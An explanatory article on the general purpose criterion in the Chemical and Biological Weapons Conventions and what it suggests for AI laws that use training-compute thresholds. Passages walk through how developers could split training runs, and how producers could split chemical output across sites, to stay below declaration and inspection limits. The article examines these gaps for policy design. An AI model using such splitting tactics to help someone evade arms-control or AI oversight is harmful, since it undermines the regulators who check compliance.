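# The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion and the evasion of AI training thresholds

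## Two weapons treaties, training thresholds and the problem of staying just below a limit

The general purpose criterion is a rule in international arms control that makes a toxic chemical or biological agent a prohibited weapon because of what its holder intends it for, whether or not the substance appears on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, both contain it. Laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models instead attach duties to models whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This gives a developer who dislikes the duties a reason to stay just below the threshold.

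### The two conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop, make, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty from The Hague. According to its *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each state must also enforce the ban on people and companies within its jurisdiction and destroy any stockpiles and weapons plants it has. The OPCW counts 193 member states. The only UN members outside the treaty are Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it. By July 2023, member states had destroyed all the chemical agent they had declared, roughly 72,300 tonnes.

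This treaty has an inspectorate. According to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), the organisation's staff regularly visit military and industrial sites around the world and monitor trade in the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, the Schedules. A member state that doubts another's compliance can also ask for a challenge inspection, a surprise visit to any site, which the other state has no right to refuse.

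The Biological Weapons Convention is older and much shorter, at fifteen articles. States that join it agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, which include toxins as well as living agents. They may not transfer such weapons to anyone or help anyone make them, and they must take any national measures needed to implement the ban. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 parties, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 190 after two accessions in 2025. The text does not expressly ban use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already did, and the negotiators were reluctant to write a parallel rule. Later conferences of the parties agreed that the convention also covers use.

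The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), Barry de Vries, a legal scholar at the University of Giessen, calls this a major flaw. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, but neither step automatically leads to independent fact-finding. Negotiators tried to add a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States blocked it. A working group has since taken up verification again, along with six other subjects. Its final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. The biological and chemical weapons conventions share a rule about purpose, but their provisions for enforcing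 it differ in nearly every respect.

### Training runs and FLOP

The AI models in this section are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. The program makes predictions about a large amount of text or other data, measures its errors and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers usually begin with a long phase called pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge. They then improve the model in further phases, such as fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of data for a particular task.

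Training computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The field calls this total "compute", and a compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies.

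*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate training compute, one hardware-based and one parameter-based. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the running time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 per cent of that speed, take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The second works from the design of the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and two trillion more tokens would take it over 10^25.

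Regulators care about this number because it partly predicts what a model can do. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which models with more compute, data and parameters make fewer errors on data they have not seen before. Compute predicts practical abilities less reliably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the ability then seemed to appear quite suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The dispute matters little to a regulator, because a sum is useful only when the answer is right.

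Compute also has practical advantages. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, so a duty can take effect before the public has the model. Outsiders can check the figure, and companies that rent out chips may be able to do so without seeing a developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold applies to the richest developers and not to universities or small firms. A direct test of dangerous abilities would be closer to what regulators want to know, but nobody can run one before training starts.

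The link between compute and capability has weakened, though. Algorithms improve, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better methods for language models were worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, performance that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about a sixteenth as much, or 6 × 10^23. A model could then fall far below a threshold that an equally capable model had crossed three years earlier, without anyone trying to evade it. Erben and colleagues add that developers now get some of their gains outside pre-training, by letting a model spend more computation on each answer or by training it on data that other models have generated. They recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. *The role of compute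 thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as a filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely.

### The thresholds now in law

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act counts compute from all activities meant to enhance a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Many other estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run.

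A model can enter the European category even if it falls below the size threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria concern the model and its effects, not the developer's reasons for training it.

The European threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Union amended the AI Act that July. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias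 and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. It mentions no new compute threshold, so 10^25 still appears to apply.

The threshold in the United States is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and is set by state law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold anywhere, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that included a threshold. The state then enacted a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It uses 10^26 operations to define the "frontier" models whose developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same number.

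None of these laws caps the size of a training run. A developer may train a model of any size if it meets the duties that follow. The European threshold is set by EU law and the American ones by the laws of individual states. No international agreement yet sets a binding limit on training compute. Treaties that would do so are only proposals, such as the draft agreement to prevent premature superintelligence that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published in November 2025.

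### Staying just below

People can get around a reporting limit by splitting a large amount into smaller ones. Banks in the United States, for example, must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. A man who wants to hide $27,000 in cash from the government could deposit $9,000 on Monday, $9,000 on Thursday and $9,000 the week after. Each deposit is under the limit and looks like the takings of a small shop. He has deposited the full $27,000, but the limit on its own has not triggered a report.

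The authorities could lower the limit to $5,000, but they would receive many more reports about honest shopkeepers, and the man could switch to deposits of $4,500. They could add his deposits together, which works as long as the bank can tell which deposits belong together. That gets harder once he uses several banks or has relatives make deposits for him. They could also ask why he divided the money, since US law makes it an offence to split deposits in order to avoid the report.

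The same problem arises with training compute. Three runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP are each below the European threshold, but together they total 2.7 × 10^25. If all three contribute to one model, the Act's cumulative count should put it over the threshold, but only if someone knows that the runs are connected. Compute appeals to regulators partly because a developer can calculate the total before a run begins. This also helps with evasion, because the developer can choose the number of parameters and the amount of data to finish on either side of the threshold.

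How hard a developer will try to evade a training threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. Under current laws, these are mostly notices, evaluations and reports. A large company may find them tiresome but can manage them, and it may not want customers to think its best model falls short of the frontier. A treaty that banned training above a limit would prohibit the project itself. Developers would then have a far stronger incentive than they do now to split a run or disguise it as something else, so a record of good compliance with the present thresholds would be weak evidence of how well they would comply with a ban.

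The basic prohibitions in the chemical and biological weapons conventions have no minimum quantity. A state that holds a small flask of nerve agent for use in war has a chemical weapon, and dividing the contents among ten smaller flasks doesn't change that, because the purpose is the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have lists and quantity thresholds, but they determine what a state must report and what inspectors routinely visit, and the ban still applies below them. An AI agreement could in principle combine a compute threshold for routine oversight with a ban on training for certain purposes at any scale, which might cover training runs kept just below the threshold.

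## How the purpose test works in the chemical and biological treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the general purpose criterion in Article II(1)(a), part of its definition of a chemical weapon, though it never uses that name. The clause covers "toxic chemicals and their precursors", except those "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention ...". The rest of the article defines toxic chemicals, precursors and the permitted purposes, but not "types and quantities".

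Two further clauses add munitions specifically designed to cause harm by releasing such chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. Any one of the three counts alone, so a drum of nerve agent held for war is a chemical weapon even if its owner has no shells. Artillery and aircraft that could deliver chemical weapons but also have other uses fall outside the definition, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The definition therefore depends on design for hardware and on the holder's intent for chemicals. Chlorine is the same substance whatever its owner plans to do with it, whereas a shell built to spread gas looks different from one built to explode.

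### The definition, phrase by phrase

A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. This excludes substances that injure only by burning or exploding. The definition sets no minimum level of toxicity and applies regardless of a chemical's origin or method of production. It therefore includes toxins, the poisons that living things produce, whether they are extracted from a plant or made in a laboratory.

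This covers a good deal of ordinary industry. Julian Perry Robinson (1998), who studied chemical weapons policy at the University of Sussex, points out in *The CWC Verification Regime* that factories use chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide heavily as industrial intermediates, and that all three were also among the first military poison gases. Drug companies work with botulinum toxins. If the definition stopped at "toxic chemicals", the treaty would oblige its members to shut these industries down.

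A "precursor" is any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, by whatever method. The treaty expressly includes the components of binary weapons, which keep two chemicals apart and then let them react to form the poison. A state therefore gains no legal advantage by storing the ingredients of a nerve agent in separate warehouses. Negotiators had considered this kind of splitting, and one of their working papers, now in the United Nations digital library, argued that chemicals with civilian uses would come under the ban as soon as someone paired them in a combination that generated a toxic product.

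The exemption comes next, and its negative wording matters. The treaty does not give a list of forbidden purposes. It forbids all toxic chemicals and then lets out those intended for "purposes not prohibited". The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, puts it this way: prohibition is the default condition. A holder who cannot point to a permitted purpose has a chemical weapon, even if the drafters never imagined the use in question. Article II(9) recognises four such purposes:

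- peaceful purposes, including industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical ones;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, which covers work on masks and antidotes as well as defensive training;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuels, lubricants and cleaners;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

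The same tear gas can be lawful or unlawful depending on the purpose of its use. Police may use it against a riot at home, but Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to use riot control agents as a method of warfare.

The last phrase, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", adds a second condition to the exemption. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the holder must intend a permitted purpose, and the type and quantity of the chemical must also fit that purpose. Its example is nerve gas for capturing escaped prisoners. Catching prisoners is law enforcement, which the treaty permits, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it. A police force that stocked nerve gas for this purpose would possess a chemical weapon even if it sincerely intended only to catch prisoners.

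### Chlorine at the waterworks

The clause works as a series of questions:

1. Can the substance kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action, or is it an ingredient of something that can? If not, the definition does not apply.
2. Does the holder intend it for one of the four permitted purposes? If not, it is a chemical weapon.
3. Is this type of chemical suitable for that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon.
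4. Is the quantity consistent with that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon.

Suppose a town's waterworks uses 100 kilograms of chlorine a day to disinfect drinking water and keeps 60 days' supply, or 6 tonnes. Chlorine is toxic, and armies killed people with it in the First World War. But treating water is a peaceful purpose, chlorine is a normal disinfectant, and two months' stock is a sensible reserve, so the 6 tonnes are not a chemical weapon under the treaty.

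Now suppose the waterworks buys 300 tonnes. The manager gives the same purpose, and the first three answers do not change. But 300 tonnes would last this waterworks 3,000 days, more than eight years, and the town is not growing. The quantity does not fit the purpose, so the exemption does not apply and the chlorine meets the definition of a chemical weapon, even if nobody finds a secret order or gets a confession from the manager.

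The manager may have an innocent explanation, such as an agreement to supply six neighbouring towns. An inspector can then compare the 300 tonnes with what those towns need, and look for the contracts, invoices and lorries that such an agreement should produce. The types-and-quantities test makes intention partly observable, because an inspector can check whether a stated intention matches the tanks, the equipment and the paperwork.

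The test is much weaker in the opposite case. Suppose the waterworks holds its usual 6 tonnes of chlorine, but the government plans to release some of it over a rebel district. The chlorine is now a weapon because its intended use is prohibited. But its type and quantity are still consistent with a waterworks, so measuring it would not reveal the plan.

| Holding | Permitted purpose? | Right type? | Right quantity? | Result |
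|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tonnes of chlorine to treat water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lawful |
| 300 tonnes of chlorine, said to be for the same waterworks | Yes, as stated | Yes | No | Chemical weapon |
| 6 tonnes of chlorine at the waterworks, for release over a town | No | No need to ask | No need to ask | Chemical weapon |
| Nerve agent for capturing prisoners | Yes | No | No need to ask | Chemical weapon |

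Whether a hidden weapons plan would leave a visible surplus depends on the chemical and on the kind of war its holder has in mind. The world produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, according to The Trench, so a few diverted cylinders would go unnoticed in ordinary trade. In *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* (2006), Graham Pearson of the University of Bradford explains that most states that sought chemical weapons wanted them for retaliation, which required stocks that would keep for years, whereas Iraq under Saddam Hussein wanted to use them at a time of its own choosing. A government with Iraq's aim can rely on readily available toxic chemicals and need not build a stockpile, which also helps it if inspectors arrive at short notice.

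The quantity test is far stronger where peaceful demand is small and well known. The treaty relies on this in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Besides plants that make the most dangerous listed agents, the definition covers plants making any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. Because this threshold is based on peaceful demand, the clause can cover chemicals not yet listed. Plants that can make less than a tonne are exempt, so the treaty sets a numerical minimum for facilities, though not for the weapons themselves.

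A purpose test is hard to evade by staying just below a limit, because the permitted amount depends on the holder's real needs and no single figure is safe. If the waterworks spread its 300 tonnes over 50 depots, with 6 tonnes in each, the total would still be far more than one waterworks could use. However, an inspector who visited only one depot might see nothing odd, and would need to know that the other 49 belonged to the same owner. The owner could also try to inflate the apparent need by building an oversized waterworks or inventing customers, but this costs more than changing a number on a form and leaves more for an inspector to find.

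### The biological version

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention states the same idea more briefly. It covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". States may not hold these in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease, such as making vaccines. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2021), the legal scholar Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion.

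The biological treaty has no lists for checking whether the ban covers an organism, and it sets no reporting thresholds. Its permitted purposes are also vaguer than those in the chemical treaty. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the treaty leaves "peaceful purposes" undefined, apart from a mention of disease prevention in a later article. "Protective" can cover protective clothing, filters and similar equipment. The treaty does not mention law enforcement, which the chemical treaty lists as a separate purpose.

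A subtler difference is that the chemical clause contains the word "intended" and the biological clause does not. Suppose a laboratory has a small stock of anthrax bacteria, no more than a vaccine developer would need, and its director plans to use it in an attack. Under the chemical wording, that plan would be enough to make the stock a weapon. Under the biological wording, a lawyer would have to argue that the stock has no peaceful justification, although an identical stock in a vaccine laboratory does. This is a good argument, since the justification has to be the holder's own, but it is unnecessary under the chemical treaty, which tests intention and quantity separately.

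Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose for biological agents than for chemical ones. Making a tonne of nerve agent takes roughly a tonne of ingredients, but a vial of bacteria can be grown into a vat. At an arms trade conference in Geneva in 1925, the Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, argued that a biological weapon released on a very small scale could spread by itself, and that states could make one cheaply and in complete secrecy. His speech, reproduced in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), persuaded the conference to put bacteriological warfare back into its text. A laboratory could keep no more bacteria than it could justify until shortly before an attack, so inspectors would have to rely more on other signs, such as spraying equipment or large fermenters with no product to sell.

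Toxins come under both conventions because they are biological in origin and chemical in effect. The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" keeps synthetic toxins from falling outside both. It was added late, and an earlier draft in the US diplomatic record, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, lacks both it and the word "protective".

### Where the criterion came from

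The purpose test grew out of failed attempts to control the chemicals themselves. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on chemical warfare concluded that states could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several war gases had growing peacetime uses. It also concluded that states could not prohibit or supervise research that might discover new gases. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that the experts proposed banning only the gassing of cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overruled them and secured a ban on all use of gas in war, but France never ratified the treaty and it did not enter into force.

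The difficulty came up again at Geneva in 1925. The US delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". A French colonel asked how to tell these from gases with other uses. The conference's military committee put the problem to scientists, and *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015) quotes their answers at length. They said that everything an army needed for chemical warfare was in everyday use in peacetime industry. André Mayer, a professor at the Collège de France, saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. A chemist from Columbia University warned that factories could switch from one to the other almost overnight.

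The committee also learned that farmers now used several chemicals that factories had made only for military purposes during the war. A list of purely military chemicals drawn up in 1918 would therefore have banned useful products by 1925. The delegates also objected to an export ban on political grounds, because countries without a chemical industry would have no means of matching neighbours that had one. They dropped the export ban and signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans use in war but not production. In Zanders's account, they had no good way to separate legitimate purposes from illegitimate ones.

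In May 1932, during the League of Nations disarmament conference, a committee of fourteen states refused to list substances by their chemical composition. It wanted a definition that would also apply to substances "which might be discovered subsequently" (League of Nations, *Report to the General Commission*, 1932). The committee instead used harmful effects on living creatures as its criterion, and included natural poisons such as curare and snake venom.

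The committee also declined to exempt the milder gases, because an army under attack would have trouble telling which gas the enemy had used and might accuse it wrongly in good faith, and because any ranking of gases by harmfulness would need constant revision. It held that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". It therefore condemned their use "for the purpose of injuring an adversary", but not their use in disinfectants, medicines and pest control. It condemned projectiles and devices themselves if they were specially constructed for chemical warfare, much as the modern treaty does.

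The Soviet delegation complained that the report dealt mainly with the use of chemicals in wartime and so added only a few details to the Geneva Protocol. It wanted above all to stop states preparing for chemical war in peacetime, by banning as many lethal substances and appliances as possible. The complaint had some force, because the purpose of chlorine in a factory is harder to judge than that of gas on a battlefield, and the committee had deliberately left the methods of enforcement to others. According to The Trench, the draft disarmament treaty before the same conference was the first text to set out the criterion in full. But the conference never agreed on a treaty and formally ended in 1937.

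The purpose test entered binding law with the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had suggested dealing with biological weapons first and separately, and it offered a draft in 1969. The Soviet Union gave up its demand for a combined treaty in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers presented identical drafts, according to UNODA. That November, a British minister told Parliament that the result covered much the same ground as the British draft but came directly from a Soviet redraft. He was answering a question about whether the government would try to restore an automatic UN investigation of alleged attacks (Hansard, 1971). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, judged the result more harshly, saying that private talks between Washington and Moscow gutted many of the British draft's strong points. Those talks dropped the automatic investigation but kept the purpose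 test.

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention then copied the purpose test. The clause had its final wording by August 1992, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). Robinson gave the negotiators' two main reasons in *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, his evidence to a British parliamentary committee in 2000. Many chemicals are equally useful in peace and war, so a treaty could ban only certain uses of them. A treaty that listed substances might also fall behind as scientists discovered new ones. The same two facts had led the Washington subcommittee to give up in 1922, but neither prevented a ban once the negotiators defined the weapon by its purpose.

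Robinson concluded that, strictly speaking, the convention prohibits only particular purposes for which people may use chemicals, not chemical weapons themselves. Its members have stood by this reading. Before the first review conference in 2003, the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that scientific advances had greatly increased the number of unlisted chemicals that could cause considerable harm as weapons. They warned that without the broad definition, the treaty would not cover agents that nobody had yet disclosed or discovered. The conference found the existing definitions adequate for the new science, as Pearson records, and left them unchanged.

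### The missing guidelines

Neither convention explains how to decide whether a type or quantity is consistent with its purpose. Three academics, Costanzi, Crowley and Dando, raised this in *The CWC Schedules*, a statement to the OPCW's 2023 review conference. They asked member states to reaffirm the general purpose criterion and set up a consultative group to write guidelines for applying "types and quantities" in practice. Eleven other people endorsed the statement, including researchers and staff of the Arms Control Association, a campaign group in Washington.

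Their argument is based on the age of the treaty's lists. The negotiators built the Schedules around twentieth-century weapons programmes, and by 2023 the member states had amended them only once, through two decisions in 2019. The lists contained just two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, and none of the chemicals the body makes to regulate itself, some of which could become weapons. If a chemical isn't listed, governments have to judge for themselves whether it meets the general definition.

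States have already settled at least one such question together, when a conference of the parties decided that police use of aerosols that act on the central nervous system is incompatible with law enforcement. The decision covered a kind of chemical and a way of using it, and did not require states to agree on an amount.

Amounts are harder to judge. For the waterworks, a consultative group would have to decide how many months' supply counts as a reasonable reserve, and whether to judge each site separately or add up everything an owner holds. It might also have to decide whether an excessive purchase makes the whole stock count as a weapon or only the surplus, a question the treaty's wording leaves open. Two governments could answer these questions differently today and both claim to be applying the clause faithfully.

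Answering these questions too exactly carries a risk. If OPCW guidelines declared six months' supply reasonable, a dishonest owner would know to hold five and a half. The guidelines could reduce this risk by treating stocks above the figure as a reason to ask questions, and by stating that a smaller stock is still a weapon if its owner means to use it as one. They could also concentrate on the evidence an honest holder should be able to produce, such as records of past consumption and a plan for using the stock. An owner with 300 tonnes of chlorine and no customers would find it much harder to produce such evidence than to stay under a numerical limit.

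## What the chemical lists and quantity thresholds do, and who watches below them

No inspectorate could visit every place that holds a toxic chemical. Chlorine alone is held at waterworks and factories in almost every country, nearly all of which use it legitimately. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore supplemented the purpose test with lists and quantities that help the OPCW decide where to focus. The lists are the three Schedules. Most of the quantities are either declaration thresholds, above which a state must report a facility to the OPCW, or higher thresholds, above which inspectors may visit it routinely.

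The Schedules are in the treaty's Annex on Chemicals, which the OPCW's *"Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reprints with notes. Under the annex, they identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical's place on the lists therefore doesn't determine whether a particular stock is lawful. Ricin is on Schedule 1, the strictest list, yet a medical laboratory may hold small amounts for research. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists, but a cylinder of it intended for use against enemy troops is a chemical weapon.

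### Three lists and a catch-all

The Schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry needs them. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. It is mainly for chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have made or used as weapons, or that are closely related to those weapons. It includes sarin, VX, the mustard agents and, since 2020, the Novichok nerve agents. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as the incapacitating drug BZ. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine, a common ingredient of cosmetics.

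Many entries cover a whole family of chemicals through a general formula, so a small change to a molecule does not usually take it off the list. The entry that contains sarin, for example, allows a carbon chain of up to ten atoms at one position. A related chemical with a longer chain falls outside that entry, although a broader entry on Schedule 2 would cover it. But any formula leaves some chemicals out, and only the purpose test applies to both listed and unlisted chemicals.

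A fourth group, "discrete organic chemicals", has no list. It covers, roughly, identifiable carbon compounds that do not appear on any Schedule. The negotiators were more interested in the factories than the products. UK government guidance (2016) says such plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". A lower threshold applies to compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in the classic nerve and mustard agents.

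The quantities are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex. These are the main ones:

| Chemicals | Limit | Effect of exceeding it | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, all permitted uses | 1 tonne held at any time, or acquired in a year | Breach of the treaty | Country |
| Schedule 1, made in a research or medical laboratory | 100 grams a year | State must approve and declare the laboratory, which inspectors then visit | Laboratory |
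| Schedule 2, BZ | 1 kg a year; 10 kg a year | Declaration; inspection | Plant |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg a year; 1 tonne a year | Declaration; inspection | Plant |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne a year; 10 tonnes a year | Declaration; inspection | Plant |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | Declaration | Plant or site, depending on the reading |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes a year | Inspection | Site |
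| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year in total | Declaration | Site |
| Unscheduled organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes a year | Declaration | Plant |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to stay below a limit. The treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) defines a plant as a relatively self-contained area, structure or building, and a plant site as one or more plants in the same place "under one operational control". Two workshops behind one fence with one manager are therefore two plants on a single site. If a different company ran each workshop, they could count as two sites.

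The Schedule 3 rule applies to sites that "comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes. This threshold can be read as applying to each plant or to the whole site. A site with two plants that each made 20 tonnes would have to declare its production only on the second reading. The UK government (2025) takes that reading in its guidance, where it asks companies how much the whole site will produce. India's National Authority, NACWC, also applies the 200-tonne threshold for unscheduled organic chemicals to a site's combined output.

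Because quantities are counted by site, a producer cannot stay below a threshold by dividing production between neighbouring buildings, but could do so by dividing it between sites in different towns. The only limit in the table that applies to a whole country is the one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals. A government cannot avoid that cap by moving its stock between buildings, though it could still lie about the total.

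### Splitting 240 tonnes

Suppose a company makes 240 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year at one plant. Its government must tell the OPCW who owns the plant, where it is, roughly how much it produces and for what purpose. Because the plant makes more than 200 tonnes a year, inspectors may also select it for a visit, when they can check what they find against the declared purpose.

The company then divides the work between two sites, each making 120 tonnes. The government must still declare both, but neither is now open to routine inspection. If the company divides the same 240 tonnes among ten sites, each makes 24 tonnes, which is below the 30-tonne threshold for declaring a site. The government then no longer has to tell the OPCW where any of the chemical is made.

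Each state must also report national totals for the production, import and export of every Schedule 3 chemical. The rule as worded sets no minimum tonnage, so the 240 tonnes should still appear in the country's annual figure. But that figure does not show which sites made the chemical, and the government may not know about small producers. At a workshop in Bratislava in September 2002, experts from 16 countries noted that even ordinary company mergers could make the national data difficult to compile (Pearson 2002, *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*).

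Dividing production among sites doesn't change whether the chemical is lawful. If the company sells all 240 tonnes for cosmetics, they are lawful whether it makes them at one site or ten. Nothing in the Schedule 3 rules forbids a company to spread out its production, even to avoid paperwork. If the company is making the chemical for a weapons programme, every tonne is a chemical weapon, however many sites it uses. The types-and-quantities test also still applies to the full amount, as it did to the waterworks' 50 depots.

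A site can also fall below the thresholds without anyone planning it. The negotiators had finished the thresholds by 1992, and within ten years the industry had begun to change. The Bratislava experts saw it moving from large sites with continuous production towards small, flexible ones that make batches under contract. Pearson records their view that such a plant could be too small to declare and still endanger the treaty. They also pointed to industrial parks, where one manager provides services to several unrelated companies but does not control their operations, an arrangement that does not fit the treaty's definition of a site well.

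### Inspection limits and legal limits

Most of the numbers in the table determine when a facility must deal with the OPCW. A company that makes 31 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical must file a declaration, but it has not done anything wrong. A company that makes 29 tonnes does not have to file one. A smaller quantity can also free a producer from inspection, but the ban on making weapons applies to any quantity.

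The duty to report weapons has no lower limit either. Under the text published by the OPCW, a state must declare any chemical weapons it owns, with their location and quantity, when it joins the treaty. It must also declare any laboratory or test site it has used since 1946 primarily to develop them. A government that conceals ten small flasks of nerve agent when it joins breaks both the ban and the duty to declare.

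The Schedule 1 cap differs from the other thresholds because exceeding it is itself a breach. A state with 1.2 tonnes of sarin breaks the treaty even if it uses every gram to test gas masks. A state with 800 kilograms is under the cap but must still meet the purpose test. It may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts it can justify for them.

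Current AI laws mostly lack this arrangement. For example, a model trained with slightly less than California's threshold of 10^26 operations is outside the state's frontier duties, whatever its developer intends to do with it. No ban on particular purposes applies below that threshold, so developers benefit legally from staying below it.

The chemical treaty also has a weak point, the one-tonne limits in its definition of a production facility. Plants that can make less than a tonne a year are exempt even if their product is on Schedule 1.

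A government could build ten workshops, each able to make 900 kilograms of a new nerve agent a year. Together they could make 9 tonnes, but on a literal reading none of them is a chemical weapons production facility. The government could therefore argue that it need not declare or destroy them under the rules for such facilities. It could not make the same argument about the nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon in any quantity. It also could not defend the programme, because the treaty forbids states to develop or produce chemical weapons in any building.

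The drafters narrowed this gap in two ways. The exemption depends on what the equipment could produce under the best conditions, so an owner cannot qualify by running a large plant slowly. It also applies only to making the chemical, so a plant that fills chemical weapons counts as a production facility at any size. The ten workshops would still fall outside the definition, which shows how a number in a definition can reopen a gap that the purpose test had closed.

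### Who looks at the rest

A ban with no lower limit still needs someone to notice small or unlisted weapons. Robinson told the British parliamentary committee in 2000 that OPCW staff were "sighted only towards" the 29 chemicals and 14 families then on the Schedules. He concluded that the National Authorities, the bodies that carry out the treaty in each member state, had the main responsibility for applying the general purpose criterion. Pearson observed in 2006 that analysts had long recognised the criterion's importance but had paid relatively little attention to how anyone would apply it.

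Robinson's remark seems to hold even for inspections of plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The particular aim of those visits is to check that the plant has no Schedule 1 chemicals, so the inspectors are still looking for something on a list. The Bratislava experts wanted them to pay more attention to whether a plant's products were consistent with its declared purposes, which would bring the visits closer to the purpose test.

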